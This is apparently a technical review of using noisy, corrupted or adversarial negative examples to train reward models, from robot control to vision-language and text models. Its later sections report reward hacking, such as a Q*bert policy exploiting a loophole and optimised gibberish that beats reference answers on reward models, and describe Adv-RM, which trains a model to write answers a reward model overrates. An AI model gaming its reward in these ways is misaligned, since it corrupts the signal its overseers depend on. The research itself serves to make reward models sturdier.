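D-REX labels the noisier of two runs as worse regardless of what happened in them, so some of its labels are wrong. No person reviews the comparisons to remove the bad ones.

The model with three critical steps gives a rough idea of how many. Take one run at ε = 0.02 and one at ε = 0.25. The cleaner run succeeds with probability 0.98³, or 94.1 per cent, and the noisier one with probability 0.75³, or 42.2 per cent. There are three possible results:

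- The cleaner run succeeds and the noisier one fails in 54.4 per cent of pairs, and the label is right.
- Both runs succeed or both fail in 43.1 per cent of pairs, and the label turns a tie into a difference.
- The cleaner run fails and the noisier one succeeds in 2.5 per cent of pairs, and the label is the wrong way round.

The table repeats the calculation for the noise levels that D-REX uses in Atari games.

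| Noise levels compared | Right order | Tie | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 and 0.25 | 54.4% | 43.1% | 2.5% |
| 0.25 and 0.5 | 36.9% | 55.9% | 7.2% |
| 0.5 and 0.75 | 12.3% | 86.3% | 1.4% |
| 0.75 and 1 | 1.6% | 98.4% | 0% |
| 0.02 and 1 | 94.1% | 5.9% | 0% |
| All ten combinations | 47% | 52% | 1.3% |

Reversed labels, where the noisier trajectory is actually the better one, are rare, and 86 per cent of them come from pairs at neighbouring noise levels. For robot tasks, D-REX drops pairs whose noise levels differ by less than 0.3. The same rule would remove most of the reversed labels here, but 39 per cent of the remaining pairs would still be ties.

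### Why the errors are not random flips

Suppose an annotator has a 20 per cent chance of getting each comparison wrong, whatever the two runs look like. The ranking loss is then smallest when the model gives the truly better run a probability of 0.8 of being preferred, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.4 between the two predicted returns. The wrong labels shrink this gap, but with enough data the learner still recovers the right order.

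Errors in noise labels do not cancel in this way, because they are concentrated in pairs of runs with similar results, and on a tie the label always favours the run with less noise. These errors would not affect a reward network whose only input was success or failure, since each tie would add a fixed 0.69 to the loss whatever the network learned. Real networks also receive joint speeds and body angles. They can lower the loss on tied pairs only by rewarding something other than success, and the most reliable difference between the two runs is the noise itself. More data of the same kind then strengthens the preference for smooth movement.

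### What errors on similar pairs do to learning

In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) compared random flips of preference labels with errors that depend on the trajectories. A program used the ground-truth reward to compare pairs of short runs by simulated robots, and the researchers flipped between 10 and 40 per cent of its answers. They spread the flips evenly or concentrated them on certain pairs, such as runs with similar movements or runs to which the current reward model gave nearly equal returns (a low margin). The learner was RIME, a method designed to find and correct random flips.

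The table gives average final returns over five training runs with 30 per cent of the labels wrong.

| Where the errors fall | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere, at random | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Runs with similar movements | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Runs with a low margin | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Similar movements and low margin combined | 369 | 295 | 156 |

Low-margin errors, which mislabel pairs of similar movements, gave a lower return than random flips in eight of twelve cases across three robots and four error rates. They were much worse on HalfCheetah, where the robot learned almost nothing at an error rate of 40 per cent, with a return of 2 against 309 for random flips. On Walker, they were mostly milder than random flips. These results only partly support Li and colleagues' view that such errors are comparatively easy to handle because similar runs earn similar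 rewards and a wrong label does little harm. The standard deviations in the table range from 83 to 228, so many of the differences could be chance.

A test with a vision-language model as the annotator fits their explanation better. In CartPole, where the learner balances a pole on a cart, the model got 45.8 per cent of comparisons wrong, mostly when the two images were nearly identical. The learner still reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when labels were flipped at random at the same rate.

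Filtering the labels automatically may not help. Methods without error correction often did better than RIME, which was the best of the four tested methods in only 6 per cent of the HalfCheetah conditions. However, Li and colleagues did not test noise rankings, and they left out ties, the most common fault in the three-step model.

Two older results suggest that ranking methods can tolerate many wrongly ordered pairs, but neither shows what happens when the errors all favour the same irrelevant feature. T-REX coped with up to about 15 per cent of pairs in the wrong order, far more than the 1.3 per cent of reversals in the table of noise levels. *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning* (Sikchi, Saran and colleagues, 2022) reports that its method, when used to train a robot to open a door, was robust to at least 60 per cent noise in the preferences. But the learner also had recordings of an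 expert, which it ranked above its own attempts throughout training, so it did not depend on the noisy preferences alone. The paper lists the lack of a way to handle noisy preferences as a limitation.

### SPLASH

Crowley and colleagues use the noise ranking as a first guess and correct it with the game score. In their version of capture-the-flag, each team has two boats, and a team's score is its captures minus the opponent's. The noise affects which of seven high-level commands is chosen, and fixed programs then steer the boats.

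They played 100 games at each of four noise levels (0.5, 0.67, 0.83 and 1) and ranked games in which the boats did nothing below all the others. To test whether the reward worked on better play than it had been trained on, they held back games with less noise and excluded games that scored above 2.

SPLASH keeps a pair only if the less noisy game ended at least as well as the noisier one, both in its result (win, draw or loss) and in its score. In the three-step model with ε = 0.02 and 0.25, this rule would remove the reversed pairs, which are 2.5 per cent of all pairs. It would keep every tie, and ties would make up 44 per cent of the remaining pairs. A stricter rule could also remove the ties, but then the score alone would decide every label and the noise level would add no information.

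SPLASH compares whole games because a short piece might show one boat guarding its flag and another attacking, which would make the comparison meaningless. The final score also does not apply to a piece. To reduce computation, SPLASH uses only one state in 40, which shrinks a 750-second game from 7,500 states to about 190.

A further term in the loss compares the first and last states of the games. Let R₀ be the learned reward of a first state and R₁ that of a last state. The term uses

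P = exp(R₁) / [exp(R₀) + exp(R₁)].

For a won game, the loss includes −log P, which pushes the last state's reward above the first state's; for a lost game, it includes log P, which pushes the last state's reward below the first state's. Drawn games contribute nothing. The loss compares each last state with the first states of both games in the pair. As Crowley and colleagues write it, the term for a lost game has no lower limit, so it keeps pushing the two rewards apart however large the gap already is.

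Skipping most of the states also leaves the reward uncontrolled between the sampled ones. SPLASH therefore penalises large jumps in reward from one sampled state to the next and abrupt changes in the reward's slope.

D-REX and SPLASH each trained on 256,000 pairs. SPLASH's reward fit the true scores more closely, including on the held-back games with less noise. Within a single game, SPLASH's reward rose when the team captured a flag and fell when the opponent did, while D-REX's showed no clear response to either. Removing the score check, the first-and-last comparison or the smoothness penalty made SPLASH's reward less clear. Crowley and colleagues present these results as plots without a correlation coefficient, so the size of the improvement is hard to compare with other work. Part of the improvement also comes from SPLASH's access to the score, which D-REX did not have.

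The boats in the Charles River games ran the cloned policy, not one trained on the learned reward, so the games do not add to this evidence. Crowley and colleagues nevertheless take them as a sign that SPLASH can learn accurate rewards for realistic tasks.

### Disturbed replays that still succeed

In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) checked the outcome of every disturbed run. They study world models, networks that predict what will happen if a robot carries out a list of actions. These models are often too optimistic. Even after further training on its usual data, one of them gave 79.5 per cent of failing action lists a value above 0.5, where a high value means predicted success.

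Xu and colleagues took successful demonstrations in simulated tasks, changed the actions from a chosen moment onwards, and replayed the result in the simulator. The changes introduced six designed errors, such as a weak grip, at several levels of severity. Of the 822 disturbed replays in the training data, 580 still succeeded, so labelling all 822 as failures would have been wrong in 71 per cent of cases.

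The next table comes from a separate set of replays for testing. It gives the number of failures among 56 replays at each severity.

| Error | Severity 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overshooting the approach | 7 | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| Slip while carrying | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Shaking during contact | 8 | 13 | 21 | 30 |
| Weak grip | 0 | 40 | 41 | 40 |
| Early release | 21 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
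| Tilted wrist | 12 | 23 | 31 | 35 |

More severe errors usually caused more failures, but the increase was not steady. A weak grip did no harm at a severity of 0.4, caused 40 failures at 0.6 and got no worse after that. The effect of overshooting barely depended on severity. At a severity of 1.0, an early release made 71 per cent of replays fail and a slip only 9 per cent, so errors with the same severity can differ greatly in how often they cause failure.

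Xu and colleagues then trained one model with the verified outcomes and another with every disturbed replay labelled as a failure. They measured the value gap, the average value of successful actions minus that of failing ones. On 484 new failures and their successful counterparts, the gap was 0.282 with verified labels and 0.103 with automatic labels. The share of failures with a value above 0.5 was 30.2 per cent with verified labels and 57.9 per cent with automatic labels.

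The model trained with automatic labels gave low values to almost everything, including successful actions, which averaged just 0.147. An engineer who tested it only on failures would have missed this problem, because it gave values above 0.5 to only 10.3 per cent of the failures in the training data, compared with 16.9 per cent for the model trained with verified labels.

Xu and colleagues also compared disturbed replays with failures that a real policy produced by itself. They ran a policy 8,000 times and got 238 failures, most of them in two of the ten tasks. They trained one model on 140 of these failures and another on 140 failed replays. Both models had the same number of failures per task, the same 580 successful replays and the same amount of training. The value gap was 0.014 for the model trained on the policy's failures and 0.124 for the one trained on failed replays.

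A disturbed replay shares its actions with a successful demonstration up to the error, which may help the model find the cause of the failure. Xu and colleagues do not regard this as proven, because the two sets also differ in the type and timing of the failures. The test also favours the disturbed replays because all its failures came from the same six errors, so it does not show which data would be better for predicting how a real policy fails.

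The result carries over to D-REX only with caution, because the errors were designed rather than random and the network was a world model rather than a reward learner. Still, it is direct evidence that treating every disturbed run as bad can do real damage.

### Noisy copies that nobody runs

*PROF* adds noise to a recording instead of running the robot again, so the robot cannot recover from the noise or benefit from it by accident. It makes 10,000 copies of one expert trajectory and adds Gaussian noise to the observations and actions in every step but the last. The size of the noise is 5 per cent of the normal variation in those values within the recording.

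The noisy copies are not physically consistent, since a recorded position no longer follows from the previous position and action. They test whether a candidate reward gives a higher score to the expert's exact numbers than to slightly wrong ones, which is a weaker test than comparing good behaviour with bad.

A tolerance in the scoring rule weakens the test further. When the expert's return is positive, a noisy copy passes if its return is below 1.01 times the expert's. A constant positive reward gives each copy the same return as the expert, so every copy passes. If no other trajectory in the dataset is more than 1 per cent longer than the expert's, they pass too, and the constant reward gets a perfect score. In practice, the selection also relies on the language model that writes the candidates, which has a description of the task and is unlikely to produce such a reward.

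The resulting rewards nevertheless worked well. An algorithm that learns from recorded data reached a total score of 724.8 on nine locomotion datasets with *PROF*'s rewards, compared with 692.4 with the true reward. But the policies' performance peaked after one round of improvement on the locomotion tasks and after two in the mazes, then declined, even though the selected reward's score on the comparisons cannot fall from round to round. A better score on the comparisons therefore did not guarantee a better reward.

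### Inferring skill from mixed demonstrations

Another option is to replace artificial noise with differences in skill already present in the data. *Imitating the Imperfect* proposes this partly because performance may not fall steadily as noise rises. The paper gives this objection only one sentence and does not include D-REX in its experiments, so the evidence for it has to come from elsewhere, such as the replay counts by severity.

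Its method assumes that every demonstrator mixes good and poor actions in an unknown proportion, and trains a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced an action. Suppose Anna acts well 90 per cent of the time and Ben 10 per cent, and both supply the same amount of data. An action that only a good policy would take then comes from Anna with probability 0.9, and one that only a poor policy would take comes from her with probability 0.1. The classifier's prediction therefore reveals the quality of the action. Since the proportions are initially unknown, the method alternates between estimating them and scoring the actions.

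The data alone cannot show which group of actions is good, so an expert has to judge a few of the actions. The main experiments used five of these judgments, though one worked about as well.

With six simulated demonstrators whose share of good actions ranged from 10 to 90 per cent, the method sorted at least 99.9 per cent of actions correctly in the four main tasks. When the shares ranged from 5 to 15 per cent, poor actions made up 21 to 57 per cent of those it first marked as good. Further training in the simulator corrected most of these errors. On the four-legged robot Ant, the final policy scored 5,932, compared with 1,473 for behavioural cloning.

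These conditions favoured the method, because the simulated demonstrators all mixed the same two policies, exactly as it assumes, and the researchers set the proportion of actions to treat as good to its true average. When they raised that proportion from 10 to 20 per cent on Ant, the score fell to 1,756. The method needs several demonstrators of different skill, while D-REX can start from a single demonstration. The method also looks for good actions already in the data, so it is less suited to D-REX's aim of doing better than the best demonstration.

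### The cost of checking

Unlike D-REX, all these remedies need to know how each trajectory turned out. SPLASH needs the score of every game, and the method of Xu and colleagues needs the outcome of every replay. Both are easy to get in a simulator, but on a real robot somebody has to run the disturbed actions and reset the scene each time. Xu and colleagues did this for 140 replays of a task with a cup, 33 of which succeeded despite the disturbance.

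Noise labels are much less useful once the outcomes are known. Suppose an engineer runs the task with three critical steps 100 times at ε = 0.02 and 100 times at ε = 0.25. Ranking by noise gives 10,000 pairs, of which about 5,440 are right. If the engineer also records whether each run succeeded, there will be about 136 successes and 64 failures. Pairing each success with each failure gives about 8,700 pairs, all of them right. The noise is still useful because it produces the failures, but the labels come from the outcomes.

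Two hundred yes-or-no judgements are a modest amount of work. The human rankings for T-REX took 396 judgements per game, and comparing two videos is harder than noting whether a robot dropped a cup. The engineer could also check only a few runs at each noise level, and drop the comparison between two levels if nearly all runs at both fail.

Success labels also do not separate a quick, tidy success from a slow, clumsy one. To rank such a pair, the engineer must either ask a person to compare the runs or go back to using the noise level.

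## Random corruption in language and image models

A language model is also a policy. Given a prompt and the words so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next word, and a finished answer is its trajectory. Randomly corrupting the input (usually a picture), the answer, or the pairing of the two can produce a negative example.

### Direct preference optimisation

Most of these methods use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which dates from 2023. It applies the ranking loss to the language model itself, so it needs no separate reward model. Let x be the prompt, y_w the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. Let π be the model in training and π_ref a frozen copy from before training. The loss is

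−log g( β log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] ),

where g(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) and β is a scaling constant, here 0.1. Each term acts as the return of one answer, which is high if training has made that answer more probable. At the start both terms are zero, so P is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69, as with a constant reward. Once the good answer is ten times as probable as before and the bad one a tenth as probable, P is 0.61 and the loss is 0.49.

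A corrupted answer simply takes the place of y_l. A corrupted picture changes more, because the two terms then depend on different inputs.

### Noise in the picture

Vision-language models often hallucinate, which here means that they describe things that are not in the picture. Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, introduced POVID, an early method that provokes such errors with noise and trains against them. The noisy picture is

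√a × (original picture) + √(1 − a) × (Gaussian noise),

where a falls from near 1 towards 0 as the number of noise steps rises.

The model predicts each word of the correct answer from the noisy picture and the correct words before it. The rejected answer consists of the model's most probable word at each position, so it differs from the correct answer only where the model predicted wrongly. For example, if the picture shows a knife and a plate and the answer so far is "there are a knife and", moderate noise makes "fork" more probable than "plate". This is probably because knives and forks often appear together in the training data. Heavy noise makes the model predict "pixel", which describes the noise and is useless as a negative example. Zhou and colleagues therefore keep the noise low enough that a person can still easily recognise the picture.

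The rejected term in POVID's loss uses the noisy picture, so training directly lowers the probability of "fork" only for that picture. Any benefit for clean pictures has to come from generalisation.

POVID also uses rejected answers that GPT-4V, an OpenAI vision model, wrote by inserting plausible errors into correct answers. The table shows the effect of each source on LLaVA-1.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

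| Source of rejected answers | Captions with an invented object | Accuracy on yes/no questions about objects |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 66.8% | 85.90% |
| Noisy pictures | 50.4% | 85.19% |
| Written errors | 39.6% | 86.04% |
| Both | 31.8% | 86.90% |

Zhou and colleagues found that training with noise alone removed about a quarter of the faulty captions, while training with written errors removed about 40 per cent. Using both worked better than using written errors alone.

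### A cropped picture as the rejected input

Ordinary DPO can fail to make a model use the picture at all. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (*mDPO*, 2024) trained a small model called Bunny on 10,000 preference pairs, once with the pictures and once with all of them removed, and got about equally good results. The model could evidently lower the loss by learning which answers sound better, regardless of the picture.

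mDPO adds comparisons in which the question and answer stay the same and only the picture differs. The preferred input is the original picture, and the rejected input is a random crop of less than 20 per cent of it. Training makes the correct answer more probable with the original than with the crop. Another loss term, the anchor, discourages the correct answer's probability from falling below its starting value.

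On MMHalBench, a set of 96 questions with scores from 0 to 6, Bunny scored 2.28 with DPO and 2.96 with mDPO. The picture comparison without the anchor gave 2.50, and the anchor without the picture comparison gave 2.36, so each part alone improved on DPO much less than the two together. The largest gain was on questions with a false premise about the picture, where the score rose from 1.50 to 4.17. However, on another test the model's descriptions covered 67.4 per cent of the objects present after mDPO, compared with 74.1 per cent after DPO, so some of the fall in hallucination may come from less complete descriptions.

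The changed picture also breaks a step in the derivation of DPO. In that derivation, an answer's reward is its log-ratio term plus β log Z, where Z depends only on the input. Z cancels when both answers have the same input, but not when the pictures differ. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* that mDPO and similar methods ignore the leftover difference in β log Z, which shifts the comparison by an unknown amount for every pair. In their tests, a version of DPO with this mismatch scored 1.97 points lower than ordinary DPO on one dataset and 0.56 lower on another.

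Later tests also raise doubts about how well mDPO transfers. *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared mDPO with DPO and with methods that use three unrelated photographs as rejected inputs. The table shows the average improvement over the untrained model on five benchmarks.

| Model | DPO | mDPO | Three random photographs | Three selected photographs |
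|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion | 21.1% | 0.2% | 22.2% | 30.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 3.9% | −1.2% | −0.4% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion | 13.1% | 10.5% | 8.6% | 19.9% |

mDPO did worse than DPO on all three models. This is not a clean test of the cropped pictures, since Li and colleagues kept mDPO's original training settings, including a smaller β than in their own method. Their method selects photographs that differ from the original in several distinct ways, such as object, colour and layout.

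### Deleted, shuffled and replaced words

An engineer can corrupt the answer "The bridge opened in 1932. It has two lanes." by cutting it off after the first sentence, putting its words in random order, or changing 1932 to 1952. The first two changes visibly damage the answer, while the third produces a fluent but false sentence.

*Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) builds its preference pairs from equal shares of truncated, shuffled and mismatched text, drawn from short stories, news and encyclopaedia articles. A reward model trained on these pairs then guides reinforcement learning. The pairs can teach the reward model that text should be complete, orderly and on topic, but they contain little information about whether an answer is true. They also lack the fluent mistakes that a weaker model makes.

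Corruption can also introduce a misleading clue by changing the length of the text. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), word substitutions leave the length of picture captions unchanged, splicing cuts it to 0.82 of the original, and shuffling cuts it to 0.69 because the procedure also drops about 30 per cent of the sentences. A reward model could rank the shuffled captions below the originals just by preferring longer text.

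Easily visible corruption can be useful in training when the model makes the same mistake by itself. *Fast and Fluent Diffusion Language Models via Convolutional Decoding and Rejective Fine-tuning* (2025) deals with models that generate text by filling in masked words and tend to repeat themselves. Its rejected answers contain artificial repetition that starts at a random point and repeats a unit of random length. The program makes new rejected answers at every training step, so the model cannot memorise a fixed set.

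### Good answers to the wrong question

A mismatched pair contains two good, undamaged answers, but one was written for a different question, so a reward model has to use the question to choose between them.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF*, built a test called Contrast Instructions from pairs of similar questions with different answers. For example, one question asks what RAM stands for in computing and the other asks what ROM stands for. A reward model should score "Random Access Memory" higher than "Read-Only Memory" for the first question, and should score "Random Access Memory" higher for the first question than for the second. Shen and colleagues found the similar questions automatically in four datasets, which cover technical questions, translation, summaries and paraphrases.

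Their reward models, based on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, chose the right answer for a question 53.6 per cent of the time and the right question for an answer 49.4 per cent of the time, where chance is 50 per cent. Three of the researchers, voting on 100 examples, reached 82.8 and 81.7 per cent. The cause is probably similar to the problem that mDPO addresses. Ordinary training compares two answers to one question, so a model can do fairly well by learning what good answers look like in general. However, LLaMA is an old model, and newer reward models may perform differently.

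Shen and colleagues first tried two remedies that do not use mismatched pairs. They replaced words in the training answers with synonyms, and they averaged each score with the scores of similar training examples. Together these raised the two figures only to 57.3 and 54.1 per cent. They then trained a reward model on mismatched pairs from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, and used it to train a chatbot. In a human evaluation with 500 questions, this chatbot gave more useful answers than one trained with the standard reward model, which is direct evidence that mismatched pairs can work as negative examples.

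### Are crude corruptions too easy?

The main objection to random corruption is that the model learns to spot the damage instead of judging the content. Deng and colleagues make this argument about pictures that differ from the original in style or background, and it applies equally to noise and shuffled words. The ranking loss makes the problem worse, because a pair has little effect on training once the model ranks it correctly with confidence. If an obvious clue is enough for the model to do that, the pair does little to teach it anything subtler.

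Experiments with different kinds of damage only partly support the objection. Wang and colleagues found that Bunny scored 2.81 when the rejected picture was a different one chosen at random, compared with 2.96 for the crop, and they consider random pictures too easy to identify. *MCM-DPO* (2025) trained a model to describe social media pictures for blind users, and varied how the rejected picture was made. *PEA-DPO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar comparison for hallucination in LLaVA-1.5. Higher is better in both columns.

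| Rejected picture | *MCM-DPO*: similarity to human descriptions (CIDEr) | *PEA-DPO*: MMHalBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 208.0 | – |
| Random crop | 205.2 | 2.69 |
| Entirely black | 200.4 | 2.90 |
| Random other picture | 194.7 | – |
| Rotated by 10 to 80 degrees | 191.4 | 2.47 |
| 30% of blocks masked at random | – | 2.64 |
| Most informative 9% masked | – | 3.03 |
| No picture comparison | – | 2.81 |

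*MCM-DPO* concludes that rejected pictures generally work better when they resemble the original. The black picture is an exception. It is the easiest to tell from the original, yet it beat rotation in both studies and the crop in one. This is probably because a black picture contains no evidence for the answer, so the label "worse" is certainly right. A rotated picture still shows every object, so the answer is still correct for it.

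In Feng and colleagues' test, three of the four crude corruptions scored lower than training with no picture comparison. Their method makes 30 random masks for each picture, each covering 9 per cent of it, and keeps the one that changes the picture most according to CLIP, a network that measures how similar pictures are. This mask did much better than a random one that covered more than three times as much, just as a random action does more damage in a critical state. But MMHalBench has only 96 questions, so the smaller differences in its scores are unreliable.

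The strength of the noise also matters. *MCM-DPO* reports CIDEr scores of 188.3 after 300 noise steps, 194.6 after 500, 208.0 after 700, 205.4 after 800 and 204.2 after 1,000. Too little noise lowered the score far more than too much, which is the opposite of what the objection predicts. This fits the idea that a barely damaged picture gets a wrong label.

Harder negatives improve the results, but sometimes only slightly. Deng and colleagues used an image editor to change only one detail of a picture. On a CLIP similarity scale, the edited pictures scored 94.7 against their originals, compared with 72.9 for pictures generated from a text description. The edited pairs were harder for models to rank during training, as intended. In a comparison that did not include noise, replacing the generated pictures with edited ones raised the overall score of five existing methods by between 0.08 and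 1.23 points, on two models that scored between about 60 and 67.

Li and colleagues included random noise among their negatives. They addressed two of mDPO's weaknesses, its single negative and its lack of variety, by combining one noisy picture with two selected photographs. On all three models, this mixture produced one more hallucinated answer out of 96 on MMHalBench than three selected photographs did. On HallusionBench, a larger test, the selected photographs did better by 0.3 to 5 percentage points. Noise was therefore a reasonable addition to better negatives. Three photographs chosen only for their similarity to the original did worse than the mixture on most measures, so similarity alone does not make a negative useful.

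None of these methods searches for answers that a reward model wrongly scores highly, as adversarial methods such as Adv-RM do.

### How reward models handle disturbed text

A reward model that judges content should keep its preference when only the form of the text changes. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 26 reward models. It applied ten kinds of perturbation, five to the prompt and five to both answers, and compared each model's confidence in the preferred answer before and after. Confidence is the Bradley–Terry probability from the ranking loss. The effect size is the average drop in confidence divided by the standard deviation of the drops, so an average drop of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.10 gives 0.5.

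The table counts the models whose confidence fell by a statistically significant amount on ordinary conversations.

| Perturbation | Applied to | Models affected, of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Translation into another language | Answers | 22 |
| Synonyms for key words | Answers | 20 |
| Irrelevant web link | Prompt | 13 |
| Irrelevant username | Prompt | 12 |
| Typing errors | Prompt | 11 |
| Translation with added detail and formatting | Answers | 11 |
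| Markdown formatting | Answers | 9 |
| Added length and detail | Answers | 4 |
| Extra spaces around punctuation | Prompt | 3 |
| Quotation marks and other emphasis | Prompt | 2 |

Zang and colleagues count 21 models as failing, but their table marks at least one significant drop for 22. They suggest that reward models rely more on surface wording than on meaning. The results for synonyms and translation support this, although a careless synonym can make an answer worse, which would justify some loss of confidence. Models were much more stable on mathematics and code than on conversation and safety.

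Training on shuffled or misspelt negatives rewards a model for attending to form, which may worsen a weakness that most of these models already have. Zang and colleagues did not test how such training affects robustness.

To test whether the weakness affects later training, they took five low-risk and five high-risk reward models and used each to train one language model on clean data and another on perturbed data. GPT-4o then compared the two models' answers. The riskier the reward model, the less often the model trained on perturbed data won, with a rank correlation of −0.881. The correlation across all 26 reward models is probably weaker, because choosing from the two extremes makes a strong correlation more likely.

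## Bad behaviour that random noise does not reach

Some of the worst behaviour hardly ever happens by chance, so random changes to actions or words rarely produce it. Chen and colleagues give the example of a simulated cheetah that should run forward. Random actions leave it about where it was, while a policy that runs backward gets a far lower return. Running backward is worse-than-random behaviour, meaning its return is below that of a policy choosing actions uniformly at random, and a ranking made from noisy runs contains no examples this bad.

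### A walk along a line

If we replace the cheetah with a walker that takes 100 steps of +1 or −1, and its return is its final position, the good policy always steps forward. At noise level ε, each step is random with probability ε, and half of the random steps still go forward, so the average final position is 100(1 − ε). This average falls from 100 to 0 as ε rises from 0 to 1, and never goes below 0.

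Single runs vary around this average, with a standard deviation of 10 at full noise. About 46 per cent of walks end below 0, but only about 2.8 per cent end at −20 or lower, and about three in ten million end at −50 or lower. D-REX uses 20 runs per noise level in its Atari experiments. The worst of 20 random walks typically ends near −19, while a policy that always steps backward ends at −100.

Longer runs widen the gap. Over 1,000 steps, the backward policy reaches −1,000, while the random walk's standard deviation grows only to 32.

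| Policy | Average final position | Standard deviation | Average number of reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, ε = 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Forward, ε = 0.25 | 75 | 6.6 | 21.7 |
| Forward, ε = 0.5 | 50 | 8.7 | 37.1 |
| Forward, ε = 0.75 | 25 | 9.7 | 46.4 |
| Random, ε = 1 | 0 | 10 | 49.5 |
| Backward | −100 | 0 | 0 |

A reversal is a step in the opposite direction to the one before.

### When the reward ranks the unseen run correctly

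A learned reward may rank the backward run last even if the training data contain no such run. Suppose the reward depends only on the direction of each step. A random walk contains about 50 backward steps, and noisier runs contain more of them than less noisy runs, so the ranking loss gives a backward step a lower reward than a forward one. A run of 100 backward steps then correctly has the lowest return of any possible run.

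The result is less certain if the reward depends on position. Hardly any training run goes below −30, so the network can assign almost any value to positions below that. The cheetah is between these cases. When it flails at random, it sometimes slides backward briefly but never reaches the speed of a backward gallop.

The learner may also learn the wrong feature. A reward that only penalises reversals ranks the five noise levels correctly, but gives the backward policy the same perfect score as the forward one. Distance separates the high noise levels much better, since the average number of reversals rises by only 3 between ε = 0.75 and ε = 1. A learner that can measure distance should therefore rely mostly on it, but one that receives joint movements and not the direction of travel cannot.

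The closest evidence comes from Huo and colleagues, who tested rewards learned from noise on runs better than the training data. The rewards worked on HalfCheetah but not on Hopper. The coverage objection is therefore too strong if it means that a reward can never be right about behaviour missing from its training data. The objection is more convincing when the harm depends on something the noise does not change or requires many coordinated actions.

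### Many pairs and one constraint

Suppose the walker is a delivery robot that also uploads photographs of the houses it passes, and people object to the photographs. Noise in its steps hardly affects the number of uploads. Two runs at neighbouring noise levels differ by about 25 metres on average, but by at most one photograph.

With a reward of w₁ per metre and w₂ per photograph, each ranked pair gives roughly the inequality

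25w₁ + d·w₂ > 0, where d lies between −1 and 1.

The first pair rules out half of all possible directions for the weights. Every later pair cuts along nearly the same plane, at most 2.3 degrees from w₁ = 0. Thousands of such pairs still leave at least 48.7 per cent of the original directions, so the estimate that each comparison halves the remaining directions does not apply here. The robot learns that moving forward is good, but the sign of w₂ remains unknown. A single comparison between two runs of equal length, one with more photographs than the other, would determine it.

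Random noise misses coordinated bad behaviour for a different reason. Suppose a gate opens only after one particular sequence of 20 steps. A walk of 100 steps has 81 places where the sequence could begin, and at full noise it has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance of occurring at each, so the chance of opening the gate is below 1 in 12,000 per run. If opening it is harmful, the learner will almost certainly never see the harm. Shuffled words are similarly unlikely to form a persuasive false argument.

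### Three gaps with different remedies

The objection covers several kinds of missing behaviour, and a method that supplies one kind may do nothing for the others.

Random noise does not produce the very low returns of worse-than-random behaviour, such as the backward run. The lack of such examples does little harm if the learned reward rises with the true return, because the reward then ranks these runs last.

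Skilled pursuit of a wrong goal is harder to deal with. The delivery robot might carry a parcel quickly and smoothly to the wrong house. In a noise ranking, skill and progress towards the right goal decline together, so the labels cannot separate them. A reward learned from these labels may give smooth movement a high score, and so rank the smooth delivery to the wrong house above a clumsy delivery to the right one. Such behaviour can also have a high return. The Q*bert policy that exploited a loophole instead of playing the intended game scored more points than any demonstrator.

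The remaining gap is behaviour that a reward model wrongly scores as good. An answer that fools one model may not fool another. These errors become serious when someone optimises a policy against the reward model, and random sampling is a poor way to find them. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, found that random strings averaged −3.42 on a leading reward model and never beat the reference answers, which averaged 17.48. Gibberish found by optimisation beat the reference answers in at least 97.6 per cent of cases.

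### Searching instead of sampling

Adversarial search uses optimisation instead of random noise to find negative examples. It looks for behaviour that is bad, or that a reward model wrongly scores as good. SCRIM searches for bad behaviour with an adversary that learns small disturbances that make a robot fail.

The most useful behaviours to search for are those that the current reward ranks wrongly, and recognising them requires a source of judgement other than that reward. The simplest way to find a backward run is to train a policy to make the learned reward as low as possible. But if the reward already favours forward movement, the backward run is already at the bottom of the ranking, so the new pair changes almost nothing.

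### Adv-RM

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses another reward model for that second judgement. Its method, Adv-RM, trains a language model to write answers that the target reward model scores highly and the other scores very low.

Let R₁ be the target's score and R₂ the other model's score, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let T(x) be the target's average score for ordinary answers to prompt x. The attacking model receives a reward of

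- R₁ − λR₂, if R₁ is above T(x)
- R₁ minus a large constant, otherwise.

Bukharin and colleagues tried values of λ from 8 to 12. With λ = 10, an answer with R₁ = 1.5 and R₂ = −2 gets a reward of 21.5, while an answer that scores 1.5 on both models gets −13.5. The threshold is meant to exclude answers that score badly on both models. Without it, an answer that scores −2 on both would get 18, even though neither model overrates it.

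After training, a filter keeps an answer only if R₁ is above the threshold and the disagreement is more than 1.96 standard deviations above its average for ordinary answers. In a test of each component, the full method succeeded in 93 per cent of cases, compared with 73 per cent without the filter, 16 per cent with equal weights for the two models, and zero without the threshold.

Disagreement between reward models is a good sign of low quality only when it is extreme. Bukharin and colleagues measured how disagreement correlated with the score of a third, larger model that stood in for human judgement. The correlation was −0.05 for ordinary answers and −0.70 for the answers that Adv-RM found, so they use disagreement to find bad examples rather than as a general penalty during training.

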